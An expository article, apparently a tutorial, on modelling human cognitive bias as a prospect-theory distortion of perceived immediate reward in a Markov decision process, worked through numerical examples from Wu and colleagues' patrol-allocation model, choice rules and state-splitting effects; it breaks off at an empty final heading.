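# Modelling human cognitive bias as a distorted perceived immediate reward in a Markov decision process

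## Background: choosing step by step, and what counts as a sub-optimal action

People misjudge risky choices, often in predictable ways. One way to model this mathematically is to change only the reward a person perceives, not the situation itself. A function distorts how the person perceives each available action's immediate reward, and the person chooses by comparing these perceived rewards. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) state this model most clearly in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*. They built it for a security problem, allocating police patrol hours against opportunistic criminals. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice, and take the distortion from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks.

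A modeller needs a standard for the right choice before saying that a distortion leads someone into a mistake. An MDP provides two, and they can conflict even for a person who perceives everything correctly.

### The Markov decision process

An MDP describes someone who makes repeated choices, each of which affects both what they get now and the situation they face next. In a small example from the textbook section *Decision Processes*, Sam must decide whether to party or relax over the weekend. Sam prefers to party but worries about getting sick. The example has two *states*, healthy and sick, and two *actions*, relax and party. The rest of the model consists of numbers, and those in the table are illustrative, not the textbook's.

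| State now | Action | Chance of being healthy next | Reward if healthy next | Reward if sick next | Expected immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 1.0 | 6 | – | 6 |
| Healthy | Party | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sick | Relax | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The chances in the third column are *transition probabilities*. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. Since Sam does not know in advance how a weekend will end, the natural score for an action is its *expected immediate reward*: multiply each possible reward by its probability and add. For a party while healthy this comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. In symbols,

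r(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward for that move, and the sum runs over the possible next states. Wu and colleagues use a slightly simpler version in which the reward depends only on the state the person reaches.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If a second sick weekend in a row were harder to recover from than the first, the two states above would not be enough, and the modeller would have to split "sick" into "sick for one weekend" and "sick for longer".

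A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Relax whatever happens" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin when healthy, relax when sick". The mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed much of the theory in the 1950s, pointed out in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) that a prescription for each state is enough, so nobody needs to fix a whole sequence of decisions in advance. Over ten weekends, Sam could follow 1,024 different sequences of actions, but only four policies assign one definite action to "healthy" and one to "sick". The industrial problem in Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) has the same structure. The owner of a machine decides at each stage whether to keep producing, inspect for hidden faults or replace parts, and the state is the number of items the machine has made since the last check of each possible source of trouble.

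### Adding up the future

Sam will face many weekends, so the model adds up rewards over time using a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 this weekend, 9 next weekend and 8.1 the weekend after. The *value* of a state s under a policy, V(s), is the expected total of these discounted rewards when the person starts in s and follows the policy from then on. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the weekends never end. For example, a reward of 6 every weekend forever adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

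Values obey a one-line relation, the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where a is the action the policy picks in s. (If the policy randomises, the right-hand side becomes an average over its actions.) The value of a state is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the person is likely to land.

Under the policy of relaxing in both states, the equation for the healthy state is V = 6 + 0.9 × V, which gives V = 60. For the sick state it is V = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × V), which gives V = 50. The value is therefore 10 points lower when Sam starts a weekend sick. Part of that loss comes from the lower reward that weekend, and the rest comes from the chance of still being sick on later ones.

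### Two standards of "optimal"

The best action can be defined as the one with the highest expected immediate reward, or as the one with the highest long-run value, which also counts later rewards. By the first standard, a healthy Sam should party, since 8 is greater than 6, and a sick Sam should relax, since 0.5 is greater than −1. Someone who uses only the first standard is *myopic*. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, this is the case γ = 0, where only the next reward counts.

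Suppose Sam is myopic but has perfect perception, knowing every number in the table and calculating without error. Sam parties whenever healthy and relaxes whenever sick. Solving the Bellman equation for this policy, still evaluating it with γ = 0.9, gives a value of 46.25 from the healthy state and 38.75 from the sick state. Relaxing throughout gives 60 and 50. Starting healthy, Sam therefore loses 13.75 points, nearly a quarter of the achievable value, despite meeting the immediate standard every weekend.

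The loss is easy to trace. A party brings 2 extra points now. It also brings an even chance of starting the next weekend sick, a state worth 10 points less to someone who relaxes from then on, and after discounting that costs 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. One party followed by relaxing ever after is thus worth 57.5, only 2.5 below the best. Most of the damage comes from making the same choice every healthy weekend. (Partying once while sick is worse still, at 44.9 against 50. No one-step change improves on relaxing in both states, and in an MDP this is enough to make the policy optimal.)

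An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an even simpler version of the conflict. From a single starting point, going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, going right gives 0 and then 2, and both routes lead back to the start. Nothing is random, so there are no probabilities to misjudge. A myopic person always goes left. With γ = 0.9, this is worth about 5.26, while always going right is worth about 9.47. At γ = 0.5, the two policies tie.

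Myopia does not always lead to sub-optimal actions. If actions affect only the immediate reward and never the next state, picking the best immediate reward each time is also the best long-run policy. Bellman described a less obvious case, in which a miner has two gold mines and one delicate machine that may break for good each time it is used. The best choice at every stage is the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, so a rule that uses only quantities from the current step is optimal for the whole process. He added that, because of a known counterexample, this kind of rule cannot be relied on in general for more complicated problems.

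Whether Sam's weekly party is a mistake also depends on γ. If γ is below 8/15 (about 0.53), partying while healthy has the higher long-run value as well as the higher immediate reward. An evaluator who calls the weekly party a mistake is therefore assuming a higher γ, which gives later weekends more weight.

Wu and colleagues use both standards. They assume that a person reacts to immediate rewards and does not plan ahead, which seems fair for an opportunistic thief but doubtful for someone choosing a pension. They call the person's choice sub-optimal when another action had a higher expected immediate reward. The defender in their security problem, however, cares about the person's total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps.

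*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead models a person who plans ahead but whose perception of the MDP's rewards and probabilities is distorted. Its opening theorems compare the best long-run policy in the distorted MDP with the best one in the true MDP, so any shortfall comes from misperception. In the model of Wu and colleagues, a shortfall against the long-run optimum mixes misperception with myopia. Isolating the effect of bias therefore requires comparing the biased myopic person with an unbiased myopic person. A comparison with an ideal planner would count losses like Sam's 13.75 points as effects of bias, though they involve none.

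### Bias and random error

The textbook MDP has a single reward, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places outside the decision maker because it defines the task. A model of biased choice needs two rewards. The modeller scores the person's choices by the *true reward*, while the person acts on the *perceived reward*.

*Cognitive bias* here means a systematic deviation between the two, one that goes in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, unlike random error. Wu and colleagues attribute bias to a different reward mechanism and separately assume that people choose their actions partly by chance. Myopia is also systematic, and by the long-run standard one could call it a bias, but in this model it is a separate assumption about how far ahead the person looks.

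Suppose a myopic Sam correctly sees partying as worth 8 and relaxing as worth 6, but relaxes anyway on three healthy weekends out of ten, for no particular reason. Those three choices are noise. Now suppose Sam dreads illness, so that a party that ends in it feels worth 1 instead of 6. Partying then feels worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and this bias makes Sam relax every time. Each of those quiet weekends is a mistake by the immediate standard but correct by the long-run standard, because the dread happens to undo the harm of the myopia and Sam ends up with the full 60 points. So whether a bias hurts someone can depend on which standard the modeller applies.

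Noise and bias also produce different patterns in data. If people perceive two options correctly and make random errors that favour neither, they should still choose the better option most of the time. A consistent majority for the worse option points to a systematic bias.

### Where prospect theory comes from

For decades the standard description of risky choice was *expected utility theory*, in which a person values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, collected choices that do not fit it. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80 per cent of respondents took the sure sum. The theory can accommodate this, since the fourth thousand may matter less to people than the first three.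 The same number of respondents also chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, which are the original options with each chance of winning divided by four. Here 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. Under the theory, the first preference implies that 3,000 has more than four-fifths of the utility of 4,000, and the second implies that it has less. Random error could pull either result towards an even split, but it would not produce two majorities that contradict each other.

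Students and university staff answered these hypothetical questions about sums that were large for them (a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month). Kahneman and Tversky admitted that relying on hypothetical choices was a weakness, but argued that the alternatives, field data and small-stakes laboratory gambles, also had problems. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) later cited experiments with both real and hypothetical payoffs that confirmed the main violations of expected utility.

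Prospect theory is their alternative description of how people choose. People value outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point rather than as final wealth, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. They also replace each probability with a decision weight, which tends to be too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. Because the 1979 version weights each probability separately, it can rank a gamble above another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and it does not extend easily to gambles with many outcomes. The 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, fixes both problems by ranking the outcomes and basing the weights on cumulative probabilities. Wu and colleagues weight each probability separately, as in 1979, so their model can also rank an inferior gamble above a better one.

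## The model: a reward as the person perceives it

In the model of Wu and colleagues, a second party, the defender, divides a fixed total of some resource among the states, giving each state s a quantity U(s). In their application, the resource is police patrol hours and the states are street corners. Both the reward that the defender counts and the reward that the person perceives depend on U(s).

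### From a resource to a perceived reward

The true reward for reaching state s is R(s) = g(U(s)), where the function g maps the resource U(s) to the value of a visit. Wu and colleagues define this reward from the defender's viewpoint, as the amount the defender loses when the person visits s, and assume that the person gains the same amount. The reward is therefore "true" by the defender's valuation, which may not be the right standard for the person.

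The person perceives the same state as worth f(U(s)). Formally, f is a function of the resource, but in both of the paper's examples it equals the true reward to the power 0.88, so one can read it as a distortion of the true reward. A reward of 100 then feels like 57.5, and a reward of 1 still feels like 1.

An action leads to each possible next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). Its true expected reward is

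r_a(s) = Σ R(s′) T(s, a, s′),

which is the expected immediate reward from Sam's weekends, with the reward depending only on the state Sam reaches. The person instead acts on the perceived immediate reward, marked with an h for "human":

rʰ_a(s) = Σ f(U(s′)) w(T(s, a, s′)).

The two sums differ in two places. The felt size of each outcome replaces its true size, and a weight w replaces its probability. The states, the actions and the transition probabilities stay as they were. For the weight, Wu and colleagues use

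w(p) = p^κ / (p^κ + (1 − p)^κ)^(1/κ).

With κ = 1, the weight equals p. With κ = 0.6, the value used in the paper, a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.058 and a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.70. The paper credits the formula to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, but Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, traces it to the 1992 revision. The model therefore combines the 1992 curve with the 1979 scheme of separate weights. The exponents also go back to 1992, when Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 for outcomes and 0.61 for probabilities. Estimates of both exponents vary, and in the studies that Stott lists, the outcome exponent runs from 0.19 to 0.89.

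Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a choice between 1 dollar for sure and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 dollars. They write that people tend to prefer the gamble, although both options are worth 1 dollar on average. Their formula gives the same preference, with a perceived reward of 57.5 × 0.058, or about 3.3, for the gamble and 1 for the sure dollar. This bias does not lower the expected true reward, because the two options are equal on that measure. A distortion lowers it only when it moves choices towards an action that is truly worse.

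### What the model assumes about the person

The perceived reward includes nothing about the future, so the person is myopic. In the published version of the paper, Wu and colleagues leave strategic adversaries to later research.

The person also has no memory. The policy depends only on the current state, so a thief who has twice run into a patrol on the same street is just as likely to try it a third time. Wu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that real people have limited memory and computing power. Someone who knows all the transition probabilities loses nothing by this restriction, but it matters to someone who has to learn them from experience.

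The person in this model does not have to learn the probabilities, because the weight w applies to the actual probability T(s, a, s′). Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.188 knows that the chance is 10 per cent but lets it count for too much. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) instead puts the bias in what people believe. An attacker on a computer network cannot observe which deception technique the defender has switched on, and has to infer it from what happens. An unbiased attacker would update by Bayes' rule, but one with confirmation bias may cling to an initial guess against the evidence, or even after getting stuck in one state. The formula of Wu and colleagues cannot represent that error, because the person in their model has nothing to find out.

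Finally, the model assumes that f and w are the same in every state, at every step and after any number of repetitions. There is some evidence against this. Juechems and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, changed the conditions of a choice task so that a different distortion of value and probability would earn the most, and in both studies people's distortions shifted accordingly. A defender who allocates resources according to a measured f and w may therefore change f and w in the process.

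The model also leaves out loss aversion, the well-known part of prospect theory in which people give extra weight to losses. U, R and f are all positive, so the person only faces gains.

### Two actions, two rankings

In the paper's example, a person in state s₀ can take one of two actions. Action a leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 2 with probability 0.9. Action b leads to one of two states, each with probability 0.5 and each worth 2.5. The true reward equals the resource, f(x) = x^0.88, and κ = 0.6.

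| Action | True outcome | Probability | Felt outcome | Weight | True contribution | Perceived contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0.1 | 4.122 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.775 |
| a | 2 | 0.9 | 1.840 | 0.703 | 1.80 | 1.293 |
| b | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.240 | 0.416 | 1.25 | 0.931 |
| b | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.240 | 0.416 | 1.25 | 0.931 |

Adding up the contributions gives true expected rewards of 2.3 for a and 2.5 for b, and perceived rewards of 2.0678 for a and 1.8617 for b. The person ranks a first although b is worth 0.2 more. (The probability weights cause the reversal; the outcome distortion alone would leave b ahead.)

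Here, both versions of the paper correctly state that a has the lower true value, but then mistakenly conclude that a is the action with more expected reward. The second a should be b. The numbers are right, and the person does make a sub-optimal choice.

### From perceived rewards to choices

Predicting what the person does from the perceived rewards also requires a choice rule, and the three usual rules give very different behaviour in this example.

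Under the *greedy* rule, the person always takes the action with the highest perceived reward, which here is action a. The rule comes from the theory of rational choice. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* defines a perfectly rational decision maker as one who always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Someone who applies the rule to perceived rewards maximises the wrong quantity, though they do so without error.

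Wu and colleagues themselves use the *proportional* rule. The probability of an action is its perceived reward divided by the sum of the perceived rewards of all available actions:

π(s, a) = rʰ_a(s) / Σ rʰ_a′(s).

The person then chooses a with probability 2.0678 / (2.0678 + 1.8617), or 52.6 per cent. This form comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which is roughly that the odds between two options should not depend on which others are available. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates Luce's central result that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option can be given a positive number so that its probability of being chosen is its number divided by the total for all available options. Treating these numbers as the perceived rewards of prospect theory is an extra assumption that does not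 follow from the axiom.

As evidence for the rule, Wu and colleagues cite observed behaviour in urban crime, referring to *A Statistical Model of Criminal Behavior* (Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2008). That paper describes a simulation of burglars on a grid of houses, in which a burglar who does not break in moves to a neighbouring house with a probability proportional to that house's attractiveness. Short and colleagues support the idea of a local random walk with findings from criminology, such as that burglars mostly search near places they routinely visit, but they assume the exact proportionality. The citation is therefore a precedent for the rule but little evidence about whether real burglars follow it.

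The *softmax* rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β rʰ_a(s)), where β sets how strongly the perceived reward affects the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches the greedy rule. In the example, the person chooses a with probability 55 per cent at β = 1 and 89 per cent at β = 10.

Softmax has several independent origins, which partly explains its popularity. One begins with the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 modelled each option as having a fixed value plus random noise that varies between occasions, with the person choosing whichever total is highest. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, but Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that noise with a double exponential distribution produces softmax exactly. Yellott proved that, for independent noise and choices among three or more options, only this distribution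 does so. The economist Daniel McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to build the multinomial logit model, which is the economists' name for softmax.

*A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Prior Beliefs* derives softmax without any noisy values. The person maximises expected utility, but their choice probabilities must have at least a minimum amount of entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The minimum represents limits on how much the person can process. The solution is softmax with β = 1/T, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the action's utility and T is a "temperature" that comes from the constraint.

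Choosing in proportion to perceived reward is equivalent to applying softmax, with β = 1, to the logarithms of perceived rewards. This follows because Luce's and Thurstone's rules match when v = e^u, where v is an option's value in Luce's rule and u is its value in Thurstone's. The proportional rule depends on the ratios of perceived rewards and softmax on their differences, so options worth 2 and 1 produce the same behaviour as options worth 200 and 100 under the proportional rule, but very different behaviour under softmax.

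Stott fitted 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory separately to each of 96 people, who had each made 90 choices between pairs of gambles with prizes of up to £40,000. Among these versions, ranked from best to worst, those with Luce's rule had an average rank of 107, compared with 117 for softmax and 120 for normally distributed noise. A greedy rule with a constant error rate, often called a "trembling hand", did much worse, with an average rank of 169. The best version used softmax, but its lead over the best one with Luce's rule could easily be due to chance, so it would be hard to exclude either rule on this evidence. Stott's version of Luce's rule, however, raises each value to a power fitted to the person, whereas Wu and colleagues fix that power at 1.

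### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Under each rule, some changes in perceived reward have no effect on the person's choices. Choice data therefore cannot distinguish between distortions that differ only by such a change.

| Choice rule | Change to the action values that makes no difference | Chance of choosing a in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Any strictly increasing transformation | 100% |
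| Proportional | Multiplying all values by a positive number | 52.6% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | Adding the same number to all values | 55.1% |
| Softmax, β = 10 | Adding the same number to all values | 88.7% |

Adding 10 to both perceived rewards does not affect the greedy or softmax chooser, but it lowers the proportional chooser's probability of picking the option with the higher perceived reward from 52.6 to 50.4 per cent, because the ratio of the two values is closer to 1. Multiplying both by 10 does not affect the greedy or proportional chooser. For the softmax chooser, it is the same as multiplying β by 10, so β can only be interpreted if the units of the reward are known.

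The table concerns the values of whole actions. Changes to f, the felt size of single outcomes, work differently because the person distorts outcomes before combining them. With correct probabilities, actions a and b have values of 2.3 and 2.5. Cubing these values keeps b higher, but cubing the outcomes before averaging them gives 19.7 for a and 15.6 for b. Cubing the outcomes therefore changes even a greedy choice, although cubing is an increasing function.

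Adding a constant to every felt outcome can change the choices of a person who misweights probabilities. For a person who weights them correctly, raising every outcome by 10 raises every action's value by 10, and softmax choices stay the same. In the example, the weights add up to 0.891 for action a and 0.831 for action b, so raising every felt outcome by 10 adds 8.91 to the value of a and 8.31 to the value of b. At β = 1, this raises the chance of choosing a from 55 to 69 per cent. Multiplying f by a constant is safer because it multiplies every action value by the same constant.

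For people who plan ahead, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a corresponding theorem, which covers softmax choosers who compare long-run values calculated with correct probabilities. Two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The other shifts reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theorem to a related model of choice based on entropy.

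In the myopic case, where γ = 0, potential shaping just subtracts Φ(s) from the reward of every action in state s, as in the softmax row of the table. Shifting reward between next states is harmless only if the person weights probabilities correctly. Suppose the outcomes of action a change from 5 and 2 to 5.9 and 1.9. The true expected reward is still 2.3, but for someone who misweights probabilities, the perceived reward rises from 2.068 to 2.132.

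The proportional and softmax rules are also sensitive to how the modeller lists the actions. Yellott imagines a choice between coffee, tea and milk, and then a choice with several identical cups of each. Luce's rule gives coffee the same total probability in both cases. But if the modeller lists only one option twice, say as two equivalent routes that both amount to action a, the proportional chooser takes one of them 69 per cent of the time, up from 52.6. A greedy chooser is unaffected. In a street network, where several routes may serve the same purpose, listing equivalent routes separately can matter as much as the distortion.

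### How much of the loss is bias

We can separate the loss caused by bias from the loss caused by noise by comparing two people who use the same choice rule, one acting on true rewards and the other on perceived rewards. With two actions, the expected loss is the true gap, 0.2, times the probability of choosing a.

| Choice rule | Loss with true perception | Loss with distorted perception | Added by bias |
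|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Proportional | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.020 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.024 | 0.177 | 0.154 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) The distortion is the same in every row, but the loss it causes varies about twentyfold. A greedy person loses 0.2, all of it from bias. A proportional chooser loses 0.105, but would lose 0.096 even with perfect perception, because values of 2.3 and 2.5 are so close that the rule picks each option with almost equal probability.

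The softmax rows show why. As β rises, someone with true perception makes fewer mistakes, and their loss falls from 0.1 towards zero. The biased person picks the wrong action more often, so their loss rises from 0.1 towards 0.2. They would do better by tossing a coin than by following their own ranking. Because noise can reduce a biased person's loss, the split between noise and bias depends on which is counted first. Counting noise first attributes 0.096 of the proportional chooser's loss to noise and 0.009 to bias. Counting bias first attributes 0.2 to bias, and noise then reduces the loss by 0.095. The table counts noise first to show what would change if the person saw the rewards correctly and kept choosing in the same way.

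Sharper choice, meaning a higher β, can make a bias less harmful. Suppose the options are a sure 10 and a sure 8. There are no probabilities to misweight, and the distortion x^0.88 keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 2 to about 1.35. At β = 1 this adds 0.17 to the loss, because the softmax chooser now picks the 8 more often. At β = 10 it adds practically nothing, because the smaller gap is still large enough for the chooser to pick the 10 almost every time. So a bias that reverses a ranking does the most damage to people who choose sharply, while one that only narrows the gap between options does more damage to people who choose less sharply.

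In that second case, bias is hard to distinguish from noise. Under the proportional rule, felt values of 10^0.88 and 8^0.88 give the same choice probabilities as true values of 10 and 8 under Stott's version of Luce's rule with a power of 0.88. Choices between sure amounts are therefore consistent with both a person who feels money differently and one who is slightly more erratic, so gambles are needed to tell them apart.

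Perceiving the true rewards may not be best for a person whose decisions are noisy, either. Juechems and colleagues argue that if this noise is unavoidable, the distortions of value and probability that people show come close to maximising reward. A crude version of the argument holds in the example. With β fixed at 1, a person who perceives the true rewards loses 0.090, while a person who perceives them as ten times larger behaves like someone with β = 10 and loses only 0.024. However, the distortion in the paper's example reverses the ranking and does harm at every positive β.

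How much the bias harms people in practice therefore depends on how reliably they choose the option that seems better to them. Some evidence comes from Stott, who collected eight studies in which people faced the same pair of gambles twice. The share of choices that changed was mostly between 10 and 30 per cent. In the example, a softmax chooser with β = 10 would choose differently on two independent occasions 20 per cent of the time, and a proportional chooser 50 per cent of the time. One option would have to feel about 4.4 times as valuable as the other for a proportional chooser to reverse only 30 per cent of the time, and about 18 times as valuable for 10 per cent.

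This is only a rough guide, because reversal rates differ a lot between questions, and two options as close as 2.3 and 2.5 should produce more reversals than most. Still, the plain proportional rule looks too erratic for choices like these. Wu and colleagues adopt it, and as a result the bias hardly matters in their own example, where it adds 0.009 to a loss of 0.096. At β = 10, the same bias accounts for most of the loss.

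## How distorted outcomes and distorted probabilities change a single choice

A greedy person who misperceives rewards makes a mistake only if the distortion changes which action looks best. Many distortions cannot do this, however strong. The distortion in Wu and colleagues' example reverses the ranking of actions a and b, but much of that reversal comes from the number of states the modeller drew.

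### The two functions

The outcome distortion of Wu and colleagues, f(x) = x^0.88, covers only gains. The full version in prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point r, the level that the person treats as neutral:

f(x) = (x − r)^α for outcomes at or above r,

f(x) = −λ(r − x)^β for outcomes below r.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses this form for the human players in simulated games and gives α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 as typical values. Exponents below 1 produce *diminishing sensitivity*. Raising a gain from 10 to 20 adds 6.4 to the felt value, while raising it from 110 to 120 adds only 5.0. The factor λ produces *loss aversion*, so a gain of 100 feels like 57.5 and a loss of 100 like −129.5.

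*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) requires every loss to feel at least as large as a gain of the same size. Power functions meet this requirement only if α and β are equal. If α is larger, a big enough gain outweighs the matching loss, and if β is larger, a small enough gain does.

The choice can depend on the reference point. Suppose the person in the example treats 2.5 as neutral, perhaps because action b guarantees it. Action b then feels like 0, and action a becomes a 10 per cent chance of gaining 2.5 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 0.5. After both distortions, action a feels like −0.44, so the person correctly takes b. Wu and colleagues in effect put the reference point at zero, but Waldner and colleagues point out that it could equally come from past rewards or from expectations.

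For the probability weight w(p), the distortion gets stronger as the exponent κ falls further below 1:

| κ | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.483 | 0.837 |
| 0.6 | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.703 |

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) reports empirical estimates that people switch from overweighting to underweighting probabilities at about one third. This curve also crosses over at about one third when κ = 0.6. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape as another case of diminishing sensitivity, with impossibility and certainty as the reference points. At κ = 0.6, raising a probability from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.297 to its weight, about five times as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.7.

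### Distortions that cannot change a greedy choice

Suppose an action with total reward r feels worth h(r) to the person, where h is strictly increasing and the same for every action. For any two actions a and b, if r_b > r_a, then h(r_b) > h(r_a), so the action with the highest reward also feels best. A greedy person takes that action and loses no reward, even if h maps a reward of 1,000 to 3.

Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for one-step problems. They assume only that the distortion h never decreases, which is slightly too weak. If h is flat over some range, two different rewards can feel equal, and the person may then pick the worse one. Their result does not involve probability weights, because each action in their model has a fixed reward that does not depend on what happens next.

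Lee and colleagues admit that the result may seem counterintuitive, because their introductory example appears to contradict it. In the example, someone can pay an insurance premium of 15 or face a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Going without insurance costs only 10 on average, yet people often pay the premium. Lee and colleagues answer that the distortion preserves the order of the three outcomes: losing 1,000 still feels worst, then losing 15, then losing nothing. It does, but the person has to rank actions, and going without insurance has two possible outcomes. With exponents of 0.88 for outcomes and 0.6 for probabilities, the premium feels like a loss of 10.8 and the uninsured risk like a loss of 25.1, so the person pays. Loss aversion multiplies both figures by the same factor and does not affect the choice. The theorem does not apply to this example, because the reward from going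 without insurance depends on chance.

So a reversal requires either a distortion inside the expectation, before the person averages over outcomes, or a distortion that differs between actions.

When f is applied to each outcome before averaging, its curvature alone can make a person choose the worse option, as cubing the outcomes did earlier. Any f that is not a straight line can do this, because there are two outcomes whose midpoint does not feel halfway between them. A sure payment of the midpoint and an even chance of the two outcomes have the same average value, but the person prefers one of them. Adding a tiny amount to the other makes it better on average, but it still feels worse. For example, someone with f(x) = x^0.88 and correct probabilities prefers a sure 2.5 to an even chance of 5.10 or nothing, which is worth 2.55 on average. The prize has to reach about 5.50 before the gamble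 looks as good.

A distortion that differs between actions can change a choice even when every outcome is certain. If a person undervalues an unfamiliar option by 30 per cent, a reward of 10 feels like 7, so they choose a familiar option worth 8. Tversky and Kahneman describe a related pattern in which people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls rather than on one with unknown proportions, even when they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second urn. No single weighting function w(p) can represent this, because the weight also depends on the source of the uncertainty.

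### The example, one distortion at a time

The table shows how each part of the distortion affects the choice between action a (worth 5 with probability 0.1, otherwise 2) and action b (two equally likely states, each worth 2.5), with κ = 0.6 throughout.

| What the person distorts | Value of a | Value of b | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.300 | 2.500 | b |
| Outcomes only | 2.069 | 2.240 | b |
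| Probabilities only, state by state | 2.345 | 2.078 | a |
| Both, state by state (Wu and colleagues) | 2.068 | 1.862 | a |
| Both, after merging equal outcomes | 2.068 | 2.240 | b |
| Both, with cumulative weights | 2.269 | 2.240 | a |

If only the outcomes are distorted, action b still feels better than action a. The same would be true with any other increasing curve that flattens as outcomes grow, because such a curve makes a gamble feel worth less than a sure payment of its average. Action a has an average of 2.3, so it feels worse than a sure 2.3, which feels worse than the sure 2.5 from action b.

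In the third row, action a wins mainly because the formula lowers the value of b, even though b carries no risk and gives 2.5 in either state. Each of b's two states has a weight of 0.416 instead of 0.5, so the weights sum to about 0.83 instead of 1, and the value of b falls by 0.42. Overrating the small chance of getting 5 adds 0.44 to the value of a, but underrating the 90 per cent chance of getting 2 takes away 0.395, so a gains only 0.045.

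### A sure reward with many values

The size of the penalty depends on how many states the modeller uses to represent the same sure 2.5. Here the states are equally likely and all worth 2.5:

| Number of states | Total weight | Perceived value of b | Single sure amount that feels the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.86 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 2.60 | 2.96 |
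| 10 | 1.88 | 4.21 | 5.12 |
| 100 | 5.75 | 12.88 | 18.25 |

With two equally likely states, b looks worse than it is, and with four it looks better. With three, its perceived value is almost exactly right, because w(p) = p near p = 1/3. As the number of states n increases further, the perceived value grows without limit. For small p, w(p) is close to p^κ, so n equally likely states have a total weight of roughly n^(1 − κ), or n^0.4 here.

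The greedy choice is b with one state, a with two states and b again with four. Under the proportional rule, the chance of choosing a is 48, 53 and 44 per cent respectively. A modeller who splits one street corner into four smaller locations would therefore change a thief's predicted behaviour even though the thief's situation is the same. Using as few states as possible does not always solve this, because two locations with the same reward may lead to different places later and so must remain separate states in the MDP.

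Decision theorists have long known about this problem. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) explains it with a lottery that pays a prize X with probability p. A second lottery splits this event into two, each with probability p/2, one paying X and the other slightly less. The second lottery is worse, but if p is small, its two events together can get more weight than the original event, which makes it more attractive. Decision theorists call a preference for the worse lottery a violation of *stochastic dominance*.

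*A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) describes a lottery with 100 equally likely outcomes, of which one is 0 and the other 99 are slightly different amounts just above 1. If each outcome's probability is weighted separately using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the lottery is worth as much as a sure 6.9, more than six times its highest prize. Wakker calls such violations absurd. He also cites work by Rieger and Wang showing that the method does not extend properly to continuous outcomes, because the answer depends too much on how one divides them up.

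### Merging equal outcomes

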